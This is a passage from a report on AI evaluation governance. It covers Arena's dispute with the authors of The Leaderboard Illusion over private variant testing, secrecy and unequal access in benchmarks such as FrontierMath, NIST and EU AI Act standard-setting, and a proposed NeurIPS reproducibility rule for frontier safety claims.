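Arena also objected to a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because the figure came from a simulation in which the authors had chosen the spread of scores. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box still gives 100 points from ten. Arena was right that these figures do not measure what happened on its site.

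Its better argument is that variants differ, so choosing the highest scorer often finds a better model. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured score has a standard error of 5. The best of 27 will then score about 22 points above the average variant, with about 18 of those points real and 4 due to luck. But the 18 real points measure only how much more Arena's voters prefer that variant. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would have measured that model's popularity more accurately, but they would not have shown how good the downloadable version was.

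The luck does disappear as new votes come in, as Arena argued, but slowly if the old votes still count. If 3,000 votes before release put a model's score 10 points too high, 2,000 accurate votes after release will leave it 6 points too high. It would take 27,000 accurate votes to reduce the error to one point.

### What the operators changed

Arena first replied publicly that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed, because the developer could still pick the highest-scoring variant for release and keep the others' scores hidden. In its longer reply, Arena said that it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for. But it also promised to say explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear.

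Some of the dispute was about definitions. Arena said that open models had received 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy of April 2026.

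| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees the scores of unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No stated limit, apart from the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances, with adjustments such as more battles for new or leading models |
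| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records that in July 2025 it began to give less weight to battles between frequently shown models, which widened its confidence intervals and produced more ties. Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release. The site, then called LMArena, had a looser rule in its May 2025 policy, which applied only when a developer had tested more than ten models at once.

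On other points the rules became less precise. The May 2025 policy gave exact sampling weights and promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking so others could reproduce it. The 2026 policy gives no weights and mentions only "a fraction of the data". A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same rules on private testing.

The critics had a public venue, as NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025. Arena's operators responded and changed their statistics and labels. But they did not accept the main demand, to publish every score, which would have let outsiders measure the effect of private testing. By Longino's conditions, Arena did fairly well on venues and response and worst on equality, because developers still know things about their scores that critics cannot find out.

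### Secret questions

Arena keeps collecting new questions, so developers cannot simply memorise an answer key. Other benchmarks keep their questions secret, and Artificial Analysis now gives most of the weight in its index to tests with private questions or answers. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for a test, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Yue and Vance could check the MMLU key because anyone can read the questions. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, so outsiders depended on Epoch AI to discover that 42% of the original problems needed correction or removal.

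Access to a secret test can also be unequal. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Other developers did not have that access. If a test is secret from the public but not from one of the companies it ranks, it has the disadvantages of secrecy but only some of the benefits.

An outside reviewer could check an answer key by sampling its questions. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 30 questions has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. At the 42% rate found in FrontierMath, a random sample of ten would have had a more than 99% chance of including a faulty question. The reviewer would still have to recognise the fault, which could take days for a hard problem. The benchmark's owner could publish the sampled questions afterwards and replace them, so that others could check the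 reviewer's findings rather than trust them. Each review would use up some questions, and the method only works if the owner doesn't control the random selection.

Publishing even a few test questions on a dangerous subject may do harm. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain useful instructions. A reviewer who has promised confidentiality is probably the best available check, but outsiders then need a reason to trust the reviewer.

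### Comment periods and formal objections

In government, "standard" usually has a narrower meaning than it has had so far in this report. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, cite NIST's definition, under which a standard is a way to carry out a technical process that experts have agreed on and a recognised professional body has usually approved. They argue that AI companies borrow the authority of such standards for tests they helped design, without going through the same process of reaching agreement. Even if many companies use a benchmark, that does not show that anyone consulted the people it affects.

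NIST invites comments before it finalizes a document, as it did with its draft guidance on benchmark practice. Its 2026 publication on statistical models distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which critics can use to specify which one a developer has failed to establish. Both documents are advisory, so a critic who persuades NIST must still convince companies to follow its advice.

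Tests can have legal consequences under the European Union's AI Act. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, reviews about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks. It notes that the Act gives benchmarks a role in judging the accuracy of high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", and concludes that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they evaluate. This conclusion is close to the same-grounds thesis.

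For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has officially listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a standard falls short, it can object formally, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. A researcher who finds a fault has no such right and must persuade one of those bodies to act. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives critics more time to object before companies must comply.

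The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models allow objections without rewarding delay. The Act presumes that a model has the abilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can change that threshold as technology changes. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission still designates the model as a systemic risk, the developer can ask for reconsideration after six months but must give new reasons. The designation stands in the meantime, so developers gain little by repeating old objections.

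### A reproducibility rule for safety claims

Conferences can also set conditions for the claims they publish. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. They want authors to list each safety claim about a highly capable model, describe exactly which system they tested, and give others one of three levels of access:

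- **Public:** anyone can get the questions, code and scoring rules needed to repeat the test. The claim counts as an ordinary scientific result.
- **Controlled:** independent experts examine the evidence in confidence and publish a statement on whether it is adequate. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** nobody outside can examine the evidence. Authors may mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

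The scheme would start with a checklist for authors. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff of government AI institutes would review at most five papers in confidence. Panel members would have to stand aside if they had worked with the authors in the previous five years.

Repeating a badly designed test only reproduces the bad result. Under this proposal, authors would also have to disclose the threshold they used and why they chose it, so reviewers could question the standard as well as the score.

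The most serious objection is that companies could publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's inability to meet even the controlled level is informative. This reply is only partly convincing, because Anthropic published its risk reports itself and the dispute over its research threshold involved no conference. A conference can refuse to approve weak safety claims, but it cannot make a company submit the claims on which it bases a release. The proposal would have much more effect if regulators and large customers also gave little weight to claims that outsiders could not examine.
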